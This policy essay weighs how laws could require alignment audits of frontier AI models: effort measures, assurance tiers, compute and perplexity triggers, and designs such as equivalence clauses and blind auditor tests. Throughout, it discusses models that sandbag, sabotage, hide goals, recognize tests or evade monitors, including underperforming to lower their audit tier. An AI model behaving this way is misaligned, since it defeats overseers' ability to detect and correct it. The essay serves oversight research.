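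Naming a method can help keep it working. If a rule required auditors to be able to read a model's reasoning, developers would hesitate to adopt a design that made it unreadable. There is some evidence that training can make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This improved monitorability in all three model organisms tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. The stage doesn't train against a monitor, which might teach the model to fool it. But OpenAI's November findings suggest that part of the decline in monitorability comes from general improvements in the underlying models, and a rule on reasoning is unlikely to make developers give those up.

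A legislature can also keep the list in an annex that a regulator may revise. When the European Commission amends parts of the AI Act in this way, the European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. This is much slower than Anthropic's three weeks but much faster than drug law. A revisable annex would reduce the time developers spend on obsolete methods, but revising it would not update copies of the list in rulebooks written by others.

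There is good evidence that AI audit methods become less effective and that better ones appear, but almost none on whether a fixed list slows the search for better methods. No government has imposed a detailed list on AI developers. Anthropic rebuilt its audit under flexible rules, so its record shows how fast methods change when a developer is free to change them, but not how a fixed list would have affected that pace. The AI Act's term "adversarial testing" is too broad to tie developers to an old technique.

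A useful study would measure how long developers take to adopt a newly published method, before and after a rule names the older ones. It would also track the share of audit spending that goes to methods outside the list, but companies don't publish that figure. Comparing countries would be difficult because a developer has little reason to audit the same model differently for each market. Meta, which refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice, could be compared with the companies that signed, but a company that turns down a voluntary code may also differ in how thoroughly it would have audited its models without one.

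## How could the required effort rise with capability and deployment?

A law could let developers choose their audit methods but still set how much effort they must put into searching for misalignment, with more required for models that are more capable or more widely used. The rule would need a measure of effort and a criterion for when to require more. Developers could game most of the obvious options for each.

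### What counts as effort

An early proposal, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023), was that standards or regulation could set "a minimum duration for predeployment evaluation", including the time that outside researchers and auditors get with the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, quoted this proposal in *Required Evaluations* (2024) alongside public comments on mandatory red-teaming. The European Code's example of 20 business days is also a minimum duration.

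An inspector can quickly check when a testing period began and ended, but the model may have sat untested for most of it. The model may also have changed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that developers may alter a model so much in the 20 business days before release that the version outside evaluators test is too different from the one released. But short periods leave time only for basic prompting and red-teaming, which can uncover obvious problems, and not for designing and debugging tests that might uncover hidden ones.

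*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares fixed audit periods with flexible ones, which last until the evaluators have made enough progress, and with a continuous presence inside the company. Fixed periods make costs predictable, but the right length is hard to choose before the evaluators understand the system. Flexible periods avoid that problem but make staffing harder to plan. They would also help prevent errors like the one in the sandbagging game, where auditors dropped a correct suspicion because they ran out of time for one more set of tests.

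Hours of work are closer to what a legislator cares about, but a developer could reach the required number by having junior staff reread transcripts that a judge model has already cleared. Human hours also mean less as AI agents do more of the searching. In Anthropic's test of its own audit, one person spent two hours on transcripts that an agent had used a lot of computing to produce. A rule could count computing instead, but a developer could meet it by running the same 100 scenarios a thousand times each.

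A developer could easily grant access that auditors can't use, for example by handing over a model's weights with no documentation and no computers to run them on. Even good access doesn't guarantee that auditors will reach the right conclusion. The auditors in the sandbagging game could inspect the models' internals and still recommended releasing a sabotaging model.

Counting independent teams has a similar weakness, because three firms that all run Petri's default scenarios repeat the same search. Their independence also depends on what they are free to report. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). If a developer can hold back a team's worst finding, the public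 gains little from that team's work. Sending every team's full report to the regulator would remove much of this problem while protecting trade secrets.

All of these are inputs. Only the detection rate on planted flaws rewards a developer for searching well, but an inspector can still use the inputs to check that the real audit got as much effort as the test with planted flaws.

### Four levels of assurance

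Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels that combine several of these measures. Each level sets a typical audit length, a depth of access and a degree of trust in the company's word. They call their cost estimates, given below, very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with their written reasoning; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
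| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; samples of training logs and data; staff interviews | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

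Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

The levels differ in what an auditor can honestly conclude. After an AAL-1 audit, she might write that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After an AAL-2 audit, she could say she had reproduced a sample of the company's evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

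The levels are an incomplete scale for alignment audits because much of the added confidence at the higher levels is protection against a company that misleads its auditors. Alignment auditors also have to consider whether a model is misleading an honest company. Even at AAL-3, the proposal lists unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors use a model's internals to look for sandbagging, so an AAL-1 audit would give little assurance about a model that hides its goals well.

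### Aircraft software, security products and industrial controls

For decades, engineers in other fields have checked systems more thoroughly when failure would do more harm. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, sorts each program by how bad its failure could be, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). The developer must meet 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. Someone other than the person who did the work must verify 2 of them at level D, 5 at C, 18 at B and 30 at A. Moving from level B to level A therefore adds only 2 objectives but 12 independent checks.

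Testing also becomes stricter. Suppose an alarm should sound if three conditions all hold. At level C, the tests have to execute every statement in the program, which one test could do here. At level B, they must also make the decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes four. The developer chooses the tools, but there is a definition of when testing is complete, because the statements and decisions in a program can be listed. Nobody can do this for a neural network, so an alignment auditor can't say what share of a model's possible decisions her tests have covered.

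The Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, grades evaluations from EAL1, which involves basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A high grade can mislead because it measures how deeply evaluators checked a set of claims, not how strong those claims are. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, against modest requirements written for a well-managed community of non-hostile users. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. An AI developer could likewise get a top-tier audit of a narrow claim, such as that its model doesn't sandbag on hacking tests.

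The Common Criteria offer a useful way to combine different kinds of effort. Evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it requires, the attacker's knowledge of the product, and the opportunity for access. At higher grades, the product has to resist attacks with higher scores. A regulator could score planted flaws the same way, by how much skill and time a red team put into hiding them. Saying that an audit finds flaws that four experts spent two months hiding would be more informative than giving a number of auditor hours.

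IEC 61508, a standard for the electronic systems that keep industrial machinery safe, comes closest to the problem of alignment. It has four safety integrity levels, and at the highest, a protective function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware that wears out, but not for mistakes in software design, so for software the standard provides tables of techniques. Each table grades a technique at each level as "recommended", "highly recommended" or "not recommended", or gives no recommendation for or against it. For example, tests that exercise every branch of a program are recommended at the lower two levels and highly recommended at the upper two. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique if it documents its reasons and the assessor agrees with them.

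The format of such a table would suit alignment audits, since nobody can directly verify a maximum rate of hidden misbehavior either. The contents would be much harder to justify. Software engineers had long experience with branch testing before they wrote it into their tables, whereas the evidence on auditing tools comes from a few auditing games in which the ranking of the tools kept changing.

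### How much searching is worth its cost

A simple model shows how the best amount of effort depends on the stakes and on how hard a flaw is to find. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Let L be the expected loss from a hidden flaw if nobody audits the model, c the cost of an hour of searching, and E the number of hours. Suppose each hour has the same small chance, about k, of finding a flaw that the auditors have missed so far. The chance that they still haven't found it after E hours is then e^(−kE), and the total expected cost is:

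L × e^(−kE) + cE

One more hour costs c and reduces the expected loss by about kL × e^(−kE). It is worth searching until these two amounts are equal, which gives the best effort:

E = ln(kL/c) / k

The table uses a cost of $200 an hour.

| Case | L | k | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | 0.01 | about 620 hours |
| Ten times the loss | $100 million | 0.01 | about 850 hours |
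| A flaw half as easy to find | $10 million | 0.005 | about 1,100 hours |
| Both changes | $100 million | 0.005 | about 1,560 hours |

Multiplying the stakes by ten adds only 230 hours, because each extra hour removes about 1 percent of the remaining risk. Making the flaw half as easy to find adds more than twice as many hours. A more capable model probably changes both the stakes and the difficulty of finding the flaw, since it can do more damage and hide its motives better. If the required effort depended only on possible damage, it would therefore rise too slowly.

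The model also shows why a developer left to itself might stop early. If it would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own L is $1 million, and its best choice is to stop after about 390 hours. The expected loss to everyone is then $200,000, compared with $20,000 after 620 hours.

The model's least realistic assumption is that enough hours of auditing will find any flaw. It gives a 99.8 percent chance of finding the flaw in 620 hours, and no team has shown a detection rate close to that. Extra tools barely helped on *AuditBench*'s hardest models, which suggests that each set of methods has a limit on what it can find.

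Suppose the available methods can find at most 80 percent of flaws, however long the auditors work. The chance of a miss becomes 0.2 + 0.8e^(−kE), and with the original figures, an expected loss of $2 million remains no matter how many hours the developer pays for. The optimal effort falls slightly, to about 600 hours. Another 600 hours would cost $120,000 and reduce the expected loss by only about $20,000. A new method or deeper access that raised the ceiling to 90 percent would be worth up to $1 million, the price of 5,000 hours. If the stakes were ten times higher, it would be worth up to $10 million.

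The higher tiers of a rule should differ from the lower ones in the kinds of evidence they require, more than in the number of hours. In the sandbagging game, the auditors identified one of the saboteurs with confidence only after they were allowed to train the models. A few hundred more hours of reading transcripts might not have been enough.

### Compute, capability tests or perplexity

Current laws decide which models count as advanced mainly by training compute. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so they know which requirements will apply. But a developer with better algorithms can build a stronger model with less compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These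 models included some that advanced the frontier. A trigger set at 10^26, the figure in California's law, could put some of the world's most capable models in the lower tier.

A rule could trigger a new audit based on effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms, or require one at fixed intervals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one policy 0 percent for evaluation frequency because it did neither. That company said only that it typically repeats evaluations "as a frontier AI nears or completes training".

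Capability tests measure what a regulator wants to know, but the results arrive only after the developer has trained the model and wants to release it. The developer also has a reason to test less thoroughly, because a low score means a cheaper audit, and a model that deliberately underperformed would lower its own tier. A regulator could reduce these problems by placing every new model from a leading developer in the top tier unless the developer shows that it belongs lower.

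Another possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The logarithm of perplexity, which researchers call pretraining loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models.

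Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. He did not say where the limits should be, but he expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects the main forms of alignment auditing to degrade further in the same range, and he wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for safeguards before each step up (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

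These proposals address when to stop, but a regulator could use the same number to decide how thoroughly a developer must search. Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the perplexity measure is an excellent research tool but ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A perplexity trigger could therefore have required a deeper audit for GPT-4.5 than for the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As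 Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little on this measure.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily worsen its score without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning. The second objection is especially relevant to alignment audits because Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. A trigger that ignores reinforcement learning could therefore require the least thorough search of the models whose training is most likely to have gone wrong.

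Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out. Suppose two models predict text equally well, each with a loss of 2.0 per word. If one splits an average word into 1.25 tokens and the other into 1.6, their losses per token are 1.6 and 1.25, and the second looks much more advanced. Measuring loss per word or per character solves this particular problem, and OpenAI staff said the adjustment would not be hard.

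Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which makes its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. They expect subtler tricks than this obvious one, and conclude that either the companies must act in good faith or competent auditors must read the training code and data. Using perplexity to trigger an audit would then require a small audit first. They still favor a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of measures. A developer also has less reason to cheat to get a lighter audit, which may save it a million dollars, than to avoid a limit that would stop its next model.

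Kaplan suggests tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is probably the most useful for setting audit effort, because it affects how hard a flaw is to find (k in the model above), while general capability mainly affects how much damage a misaligned model could do (L). None of the three indicates whether a model is misaligned, and *PropensityBench* found little connection between general capability and safe behavior.

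### Deployment as a trigger

The same model can need a more or less thorough audit depending on who uses it and for what. The number of users is the easiest factor to count. If a model does something harmful in one task in ten million, this will happen about once every 200 days at a company whose staff give it 50,000 tasks a day, and about 50 times a day on a service that handles 500 million tasks a day.

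A rule should also consider autonomy, meaning how long the model works before a person checks the result, and permissions, meaning which systems it can change, because the number of users is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. A single copy that can edit training code could pass its goals on to the next model, while a model that only chats with 100 million people can act only by influencing them in conversation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warned that even a restricted release of a capable and badly aligned model could pose extreme risks.

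Public release is a bad starting point for the duty to audit. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that internal use, notably as coding assistants for AI researchers, could also require evaluation first. 机器之心 reported that charts Anthropic published in December include three models from August, September and November that it had not released, and that the November model scored well above its best public model. If an audit rule applied only before public release, Anthropic could use such a model for its own research for months with no audit required.

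An auditor can also pick the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere, such as an internal tool with broader permissions than the public product. Even when the auditor picks the right system, the findings can become outdated if the company gives that system a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change.

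If the whole audit had to be finished before any internal use, it would miss some of the best evidence, which comes from pilot use. Anthropic learned how reckless early versions of Mythos Preview could be by watching its own staff use them. It would be more sensible to require a short audit before the first internal use, keep that use to narrow permissions under close monitoring, and require a deeper audit before each large increase in autonomy, permissions or users.

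### A sketch of three tiers

The next table combines these parts. An AI model goes in the highest tier for which it meets at least one condition. The hours come from the illustrative model, with expected losses of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million and k halved in the top tier. They show proportions and are not estimates for a real audit.

| Tier | Conditions | Kinds of search | Illustrative hours |
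|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Well behind the leading models; a person approves its actions | Behavioral red-teaming by the developer | 390 |
| Extended | Close to the leading models, or works unsupervised on customers' systems | White-box access and a review of the training data; one outside team | 620 |
| Deep | Can often evade monitors, speeds up AI research substantially, or can change training systems, even if only staff use it | All of the above, with permission to train the model; several teams that rely on different evidence | 1,560 |

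With any set of tiers, a small difference in score can cause a large jump in cost. If moving from the basic tier to the extended tier costs $500,000, a developer just over the threshold has a strong incentive to score slightly lower. It could stop testing once it had a convenient result, or describe a nearly autonomous agent as one whose actions a person approves, even if that person approves 400 an hour, too many to review properly. Judging a model on several conditions makes this harder, because the developer has to stay below every threshold. More tiers with smaller steps would also help, though each new threshold is another thing to argue about.

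Companies object most directly to the cost. In comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and others worried about the burden on smaller businesses. Another group replied that audits cost little compared with development. Both can be true, because $500,000 is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing but ruinous for one with ten employees. This supports tiered requirements, provided that the tiers follow risk. A company with ten employees and a highly capable agent should not get a lighter audit because it is small.

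Tiers defined by distance from the best model have a different flaw. In Brundage and colleagues' illustration for AAL-2, a company would leave the group of most advanced developers if its systems stayed more than three months behind its rivals' for a year. This could happen just because its rivals had moved faster, even if its own models were more capable than before and no easier to audit. A fixed capability threshold avoids this problem, but as ordinary models improve, more of them cross it, and the few teams able to do a deep audit end up spread across dozens of models that no longer need one.

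## Which combinations keep a minimum without freezing the methods?

A rule that sets how much searching an audit must do leaves open who chooses the methods, who can change them and who checks the work. A legislator could name a minimum set of methods and let developers replace some of them, or have a technical body reissue a list of methods. The legislator could also require auditors to be tested, or let developers write their own plans and have outsiders review them.

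### A named minimum with an equivalence clause

The regulator names a few methods and states the purpose of each. A developer that wants to replace a method has to show that its substitute serves the same purpose at least as well, and an independent assessor tests the substitute.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, combines a fixed minimum with a choice of methods. Since version 4.0, it has let firms meet most requirements in either of two ways. Under the "defined approach", the firm does what the requirement says and the assessor follows a written test procedure. Under the "customized approach", the firm meets the requirement's stated objective in its own way and the assessor has to devise the tests. A firm can choose differently for each requirement, or even for each system. Several requirements have no customized option,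 so they act as the fixed minimum.

According to Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, a firm that customizes a control must document how the new control meets the objective, a risk analysis showing at least equivalent protection, its own test results, and how it will check that the control keeps working. Senior management must approve the evidence, and the firm must repeat the analysis at least every 12 months, according to the requirement's text on WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard. An assessor who helped design a control may not test it.

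The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0*, a guide for firms considering the customized approach, recommends it only for those with strong risk management and rules out using it to excuse a missed requirement. Firms that can't meet a requirement because of a documented technical or business constraint can instead use compensating controls.

usd's *More Flexibility, More Security* (2026) describes one real case. A client of usd, a security company, customized a requirement that stops unauthorized staff from copying card numbers over a remote connection. The client reorganized remote access around documented approvals. The auditors read its risk analysis and supporting evidence, such as reports from staged break-ins, and then wrote and ran their own tests. A case like this takes two assessors if one of them has advised the client. Although usd sells such assessments, it warns of the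 high effort involved.

Few firms seem to use this option. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1*, a summary of a 2025 workshop, reports "limited use of Customized Approach due to complexity" but gives no figures. Most firms may have nothing better to propose, or the paperwork may deter some that do. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) criticizes the industry's enforcement of the standard as a whole, so PCI DSS is a better model for writing an equivalence clause than for enforcing one.

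Leading AI developers could afford the paperwork, but their assessors would have a harder job than payment-card assessors, who can simply try to copy a card number over a remote connection. Nobody can check so directly whether a new method finds hidden goals, so the AI developers' assessors would have to rely on testing it on models with planted flaws.

### A list that a technical body reissues

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that one-time standards for AI audits are "actively harmful" because they lead to many inconsistent rules that nobody updates. They say a standard that suited ChatGPT at its launch would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. They propose a permanent board like those in accounting, where the American standard-setter issues guidance whenever a new question arises.

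Under this design, the legislature would order developers to follow the board's current list of methods. The board would draft each edition with companies, auditors, regulators and the public, answer questions between editions, and drop methods that no longer work. Manheim and colleagues want the board to issue guidance and leave regulation to governments, so a regulator would still have to adopt each edition.

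They also prefer principles to detailed rules, with some rules to set minimum standards. They expect that requiring companies to announce whether they used a particular method would lead companies to use that method and treat the audit as routine. A general duty to be transparent about methods leaves room for newer ones. They concede that a board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it.

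Governments have begun to write something similar. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), in July, 20 months after the network was founded. Much of the advice is sound and specific. For example, *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total, that they didn't look at while adjusting.

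But the document covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents and tests of propensities, which make up most of an alignment audit. The network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Ten members can agree quickly only on fairly settled questions, and alignment auditing has very few of those. A law that relied on this network for its list of methods would not have one yet.

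### Blind tests for auditors

Under this option, audit teams must pass an exam, and the regulator doesn't approve their methods. A public testing body commissions a mix of flawed and sound models, lets the teams search them however they like, and scores each team on its detection rate. A team that scores too low can't sign audits until it passes a later round.

American medical laboratories work under a similar rule. For most regulated tests, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year, without knowing the right answers, and must get at least 80 percent right. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, it can lose permission to run that test. But the staff know which samples belong to the exam and may take extra care with them. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence for criminal cases, has addressed this problem since 2015 by mixing invented cases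 into its analysts' ordinary work.

AI auditing would need a body with the power to disqualify auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation under government-approved standards. They also want tiered certificates with specialties, so a team could qualify for interpretability work without qualifying for other kinds of audit work. Auditors' scores on finding planted flaws would give such a body firmer grounds for revoking a certificate than a review of their paperwork.

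### A developer's plan and an outside auditor

In the fourth design, the developer explains how its model could have acquired hidden goals and how it will look for them. An outside auditor reviews the plan, adds its own tests, and reports to the regulator. The regulator licenses the auditor and decides how to act on the report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the ones a company has picked.

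*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) would give outsiders a larger role. Government would set the required outcomes, license private regulators, and require companies to hire one. It would also audit the private regulators to check whether they were achieving those outcomes. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to lead these regulators to invest in better inspection technology, which they doubt the public sector would build. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would oversee.

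Their examples of outcomes include how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions and how often self-driving cars have accidents. A government can count these events but not hidden goals, so it would find it much harder to tell a good private regulator of alignment from a lenient one.

Leniency is a danger because companies choose their regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which private regulators compete for AI companies' business and a government sets the regulators' incentives. If those incentives are weak, a regulator can win clients by requiring less of them.

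Several American states have taken steps toward private verification in 2026:

- California will designate "independent verification organizations" under SB 813, signed in September. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. The organizations will need expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess.
- A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits after that, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).
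- Illinois requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).
- Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, which supports this kind of scheme.
- Virginia ordered a study of whether one would work, in an act listed among the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026).

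Of these, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an audit. A yearly audit is also poorly suited to the pace of releases, since Anthropic alone released new models four times between July and November. OpenAI supported both California bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they create a state regime while national and international standards are still developing.

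### A developer with a better method

Suppose a developer invents a method that finds more hidden goals than the interpretability sweep the rule names, at the same cost.

An equivalence clause lets an assessor switch methods once it has proved that the new one qualifies, but the proof may require many test models. Say the named method finds half of all planted flaws and the new one finds 60 percent. An assessor would have to try both on about 300 test models to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the new method is better, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, assuming that the two methods' failures are unrelated. If the new method found 70 percent, about 70 models would be enough. Large improvements could therefore qualify under the clause fairly easily, but modest ones would tend to be rejected for lack of test models.

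If the board reissues its list once a year, a developer who wants to use a new method will wait six months on average for the next edition, plus however long the board takes to evaluate the method. Guidance between editions could shorten the wait.

Blind tests handle this case best. The auditors can use the new method right away without asking anyone, and their score rises if it works. But their score doesn't rise if the method is better only at finding kinds of flaws that the testing body never plants.

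A developer that writes its own audit plan can switch methods immediately, but the outside auditor has to understand the new method well enough to judge it. METR took ten weeks to review Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, and reviewing a plan built on unfamiliar tools could easily take longer.

### A developer that would rather find nothing

An equivalence clause at least stops a developer that prefers a weak search from skipping the named methods. The developer could still carry them out badly or propose a less demanding replacement. The PCI rules guard against less demanding replacements by putting the burden of proof on the firm and barring assessors from judging their own designs.

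If a board keeps the list, such a developer can weaken the search by lobbying while the board drafts an edition, and then by doing only what that edition requires.

Testing the auditors keeps out incompetent teams, but a developer could still hire the highest-scoring team for only three days and give it only black-box access, so the testing body would also have to set minimum conditions for real audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

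The developer has the most room when it writes the plan itself, because it can leave out the place where a problem is most likely to be. An independent auditor should notice, but it may depend on the developer for more than its fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which the company provided free, to investigate an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An auditor in that position could do honest work, and METR has criticized developers before, but a less cooperative company could have offered fewer credits.

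### A model that recognizes tests

None of the four designs handles this case well. If the named minimum includes honeypots, a model that detects them will pass, and the developer will have complied with the rule. The equivalence clause allows the developer to use a better method but doesn't require it.

A board could respond by also requiring audits to measure test awareness. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any test awareness a model states and to discuss how it might affect the results. It also warns that a model's silence doesn't show it was unaware, and describes measuring unstated awareness as an open line of research. Publishing the list can make the problem worse, since a model can learn to "study for the test", as Manheim and colleagues put it.

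The testing body could plant flaws that disappear whenever the model suspects an audit. This would reward auditors who can make their tests more realistic or suppress the model's awareness of being tested. But the body's red team might not be able to build a model that hides its flaw as well as a future model could, in which case a good score would be misleading. Anthropic's test of its own audit did not include this kind of saboteur.

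A developer is best placed to deal with test awareness because it has real usage data and full access to the model's internals. If it also writes the plan, it can decide not to use them, and under the fourth design only the auditor's insistence would prevent that. To prevent it by law, a legislator would have to require measuring test awareness as part of the minimum, even though the methods are still poor.

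### Staff, access and secrecy

The costs fall on different people.

| Design | Staff | Access | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum with equivalence clause | Assessors who can invent a test for an unfamiliar method | Whatever the replacement uses, often the model's internals | The replacement, if it is a trade secret |
| Reissued list | A permanent board of experts | No models, but developers' unpublished results on which methods fail | The exact scenarios |
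| Blind tests | Red teams that keep building new flawed models | A recent model that the red teams can train | The answer key, and which models are tests |
| Own plan, outside auditor | Experts for every audit | Internals, training records and staff interviews | Most of the full report |

Experts are probably the scarcest resource. Largely the same people could sit on a board, build flawed models or judge a developer's plan, and many of them work for the developers. Blind tests require these experts mainly to build the models, and several audit teams can then use the same set, while the outside-auditor design requires them again for every model. Testing could also make the shortage worse, because if two of six qualified teams fail, the other four have to cover every release.

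A board that can't publish its scenarios must ask developers to trust tests they haven't seen, and an outside auditor with full access may be able to publish almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Manheim and colleagues add that such agreements should be public, so that readers know what the auditors may not say. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's contribution to the network's work, favors openness about methods, except for details that would help attackers or end up in a later model's training data.

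### A sample clause

A legislator could combine parts of all four designs. The numbers below are placeholders.

> (1) Before a model's first wide internal use, and again before its public release, the developer shall search for hidden goals in the model's behavior in staged tasks, in its internal activations and in its training data. The outside audit team shall estimate how often the model recognized a test, whether or not it said so. (2) The developer may replace any of these searches with another if an auditor who took no part in designing the replacement finds it at least as good at detecting planted flaws. Until the auditor decides, the developer may run the replacement alongside the original search at one quarter of its usual size. (3) In the first year, the regulator shall publish all scores on its blind test and disqualify nobody. From the second year, only a team that has passed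 the test within the past 12 months may sign an audit. To pass, a team must find 80 percent of planted flaws and raise false alarms on no more than 5 percent of sound models. The developer shall give the team at least the hours, computing and access it had in the test. (4) The regulator shall reissue clause 1 every 12 months on the advice of a technical board, and give its reasons for each search it keeps. If the regulator misses the deadline, the old searches stay in force, but a developer may replace any of them on a qualified auditor's written opinion.

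A separate provision would have to state what a developer must do once someone finds a hidden goal, and another could require more hours for models with greater capability and broader permissions.

Paragraph 1 sets the minimum by specifying where to look but not which tools to use, much as accountants must count inventory but can choose how. On its own, it would be nearly as vague as "adversarial testing" in the EU's AI Act, and a developer could satisfy it with a token sweep of a few activations. Paragraph 3 therefore requires a tested team with adequate time, though even a good team might neglect one of the three searches. The outside team estimates how often the model recognizes that it is being tested, because a developer would benefit from using a poor instrument for this. Its clean results would look more convincing if its model appeared to recognize fewer tests.

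The equivalence clause in paragraph 2 lets a developer start using a new method immediately, as long as it also runs a small version of the old one for a while. Because the comparison depends on planted flaws, a method that is excellent at finding those but poor at finding natural ones could replace a method with the opposite strengths, and nobody would know until an incident. Including real models that misbehaved in the comparison would reduce this risk, but there are few of them.

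Paragraph 3 could stop every release. In *AuditBench*, an AI agent fell well short of 80 percent even with the best tools. Skilled people with full access might do much better, but no one has tested enough teams to know. The trial year is meant to show what score is realistic before anyone's release depends on it. If no team came close, the regulator would have to choose between lowering the required score and holding back every new model, and companies would press hard for the lower score.

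The review date in paragraph 4 gives those companies a chance to lobby every year. They could also gain by delaying the board, because the fallback makes the old searches easier to replace after a missed deadline. But without the fallback, a missed deadline would freeze the list, and developers would have to keep running searches known to have stopped working. The fallback at least requires a qualified auditor to sign each replacement.
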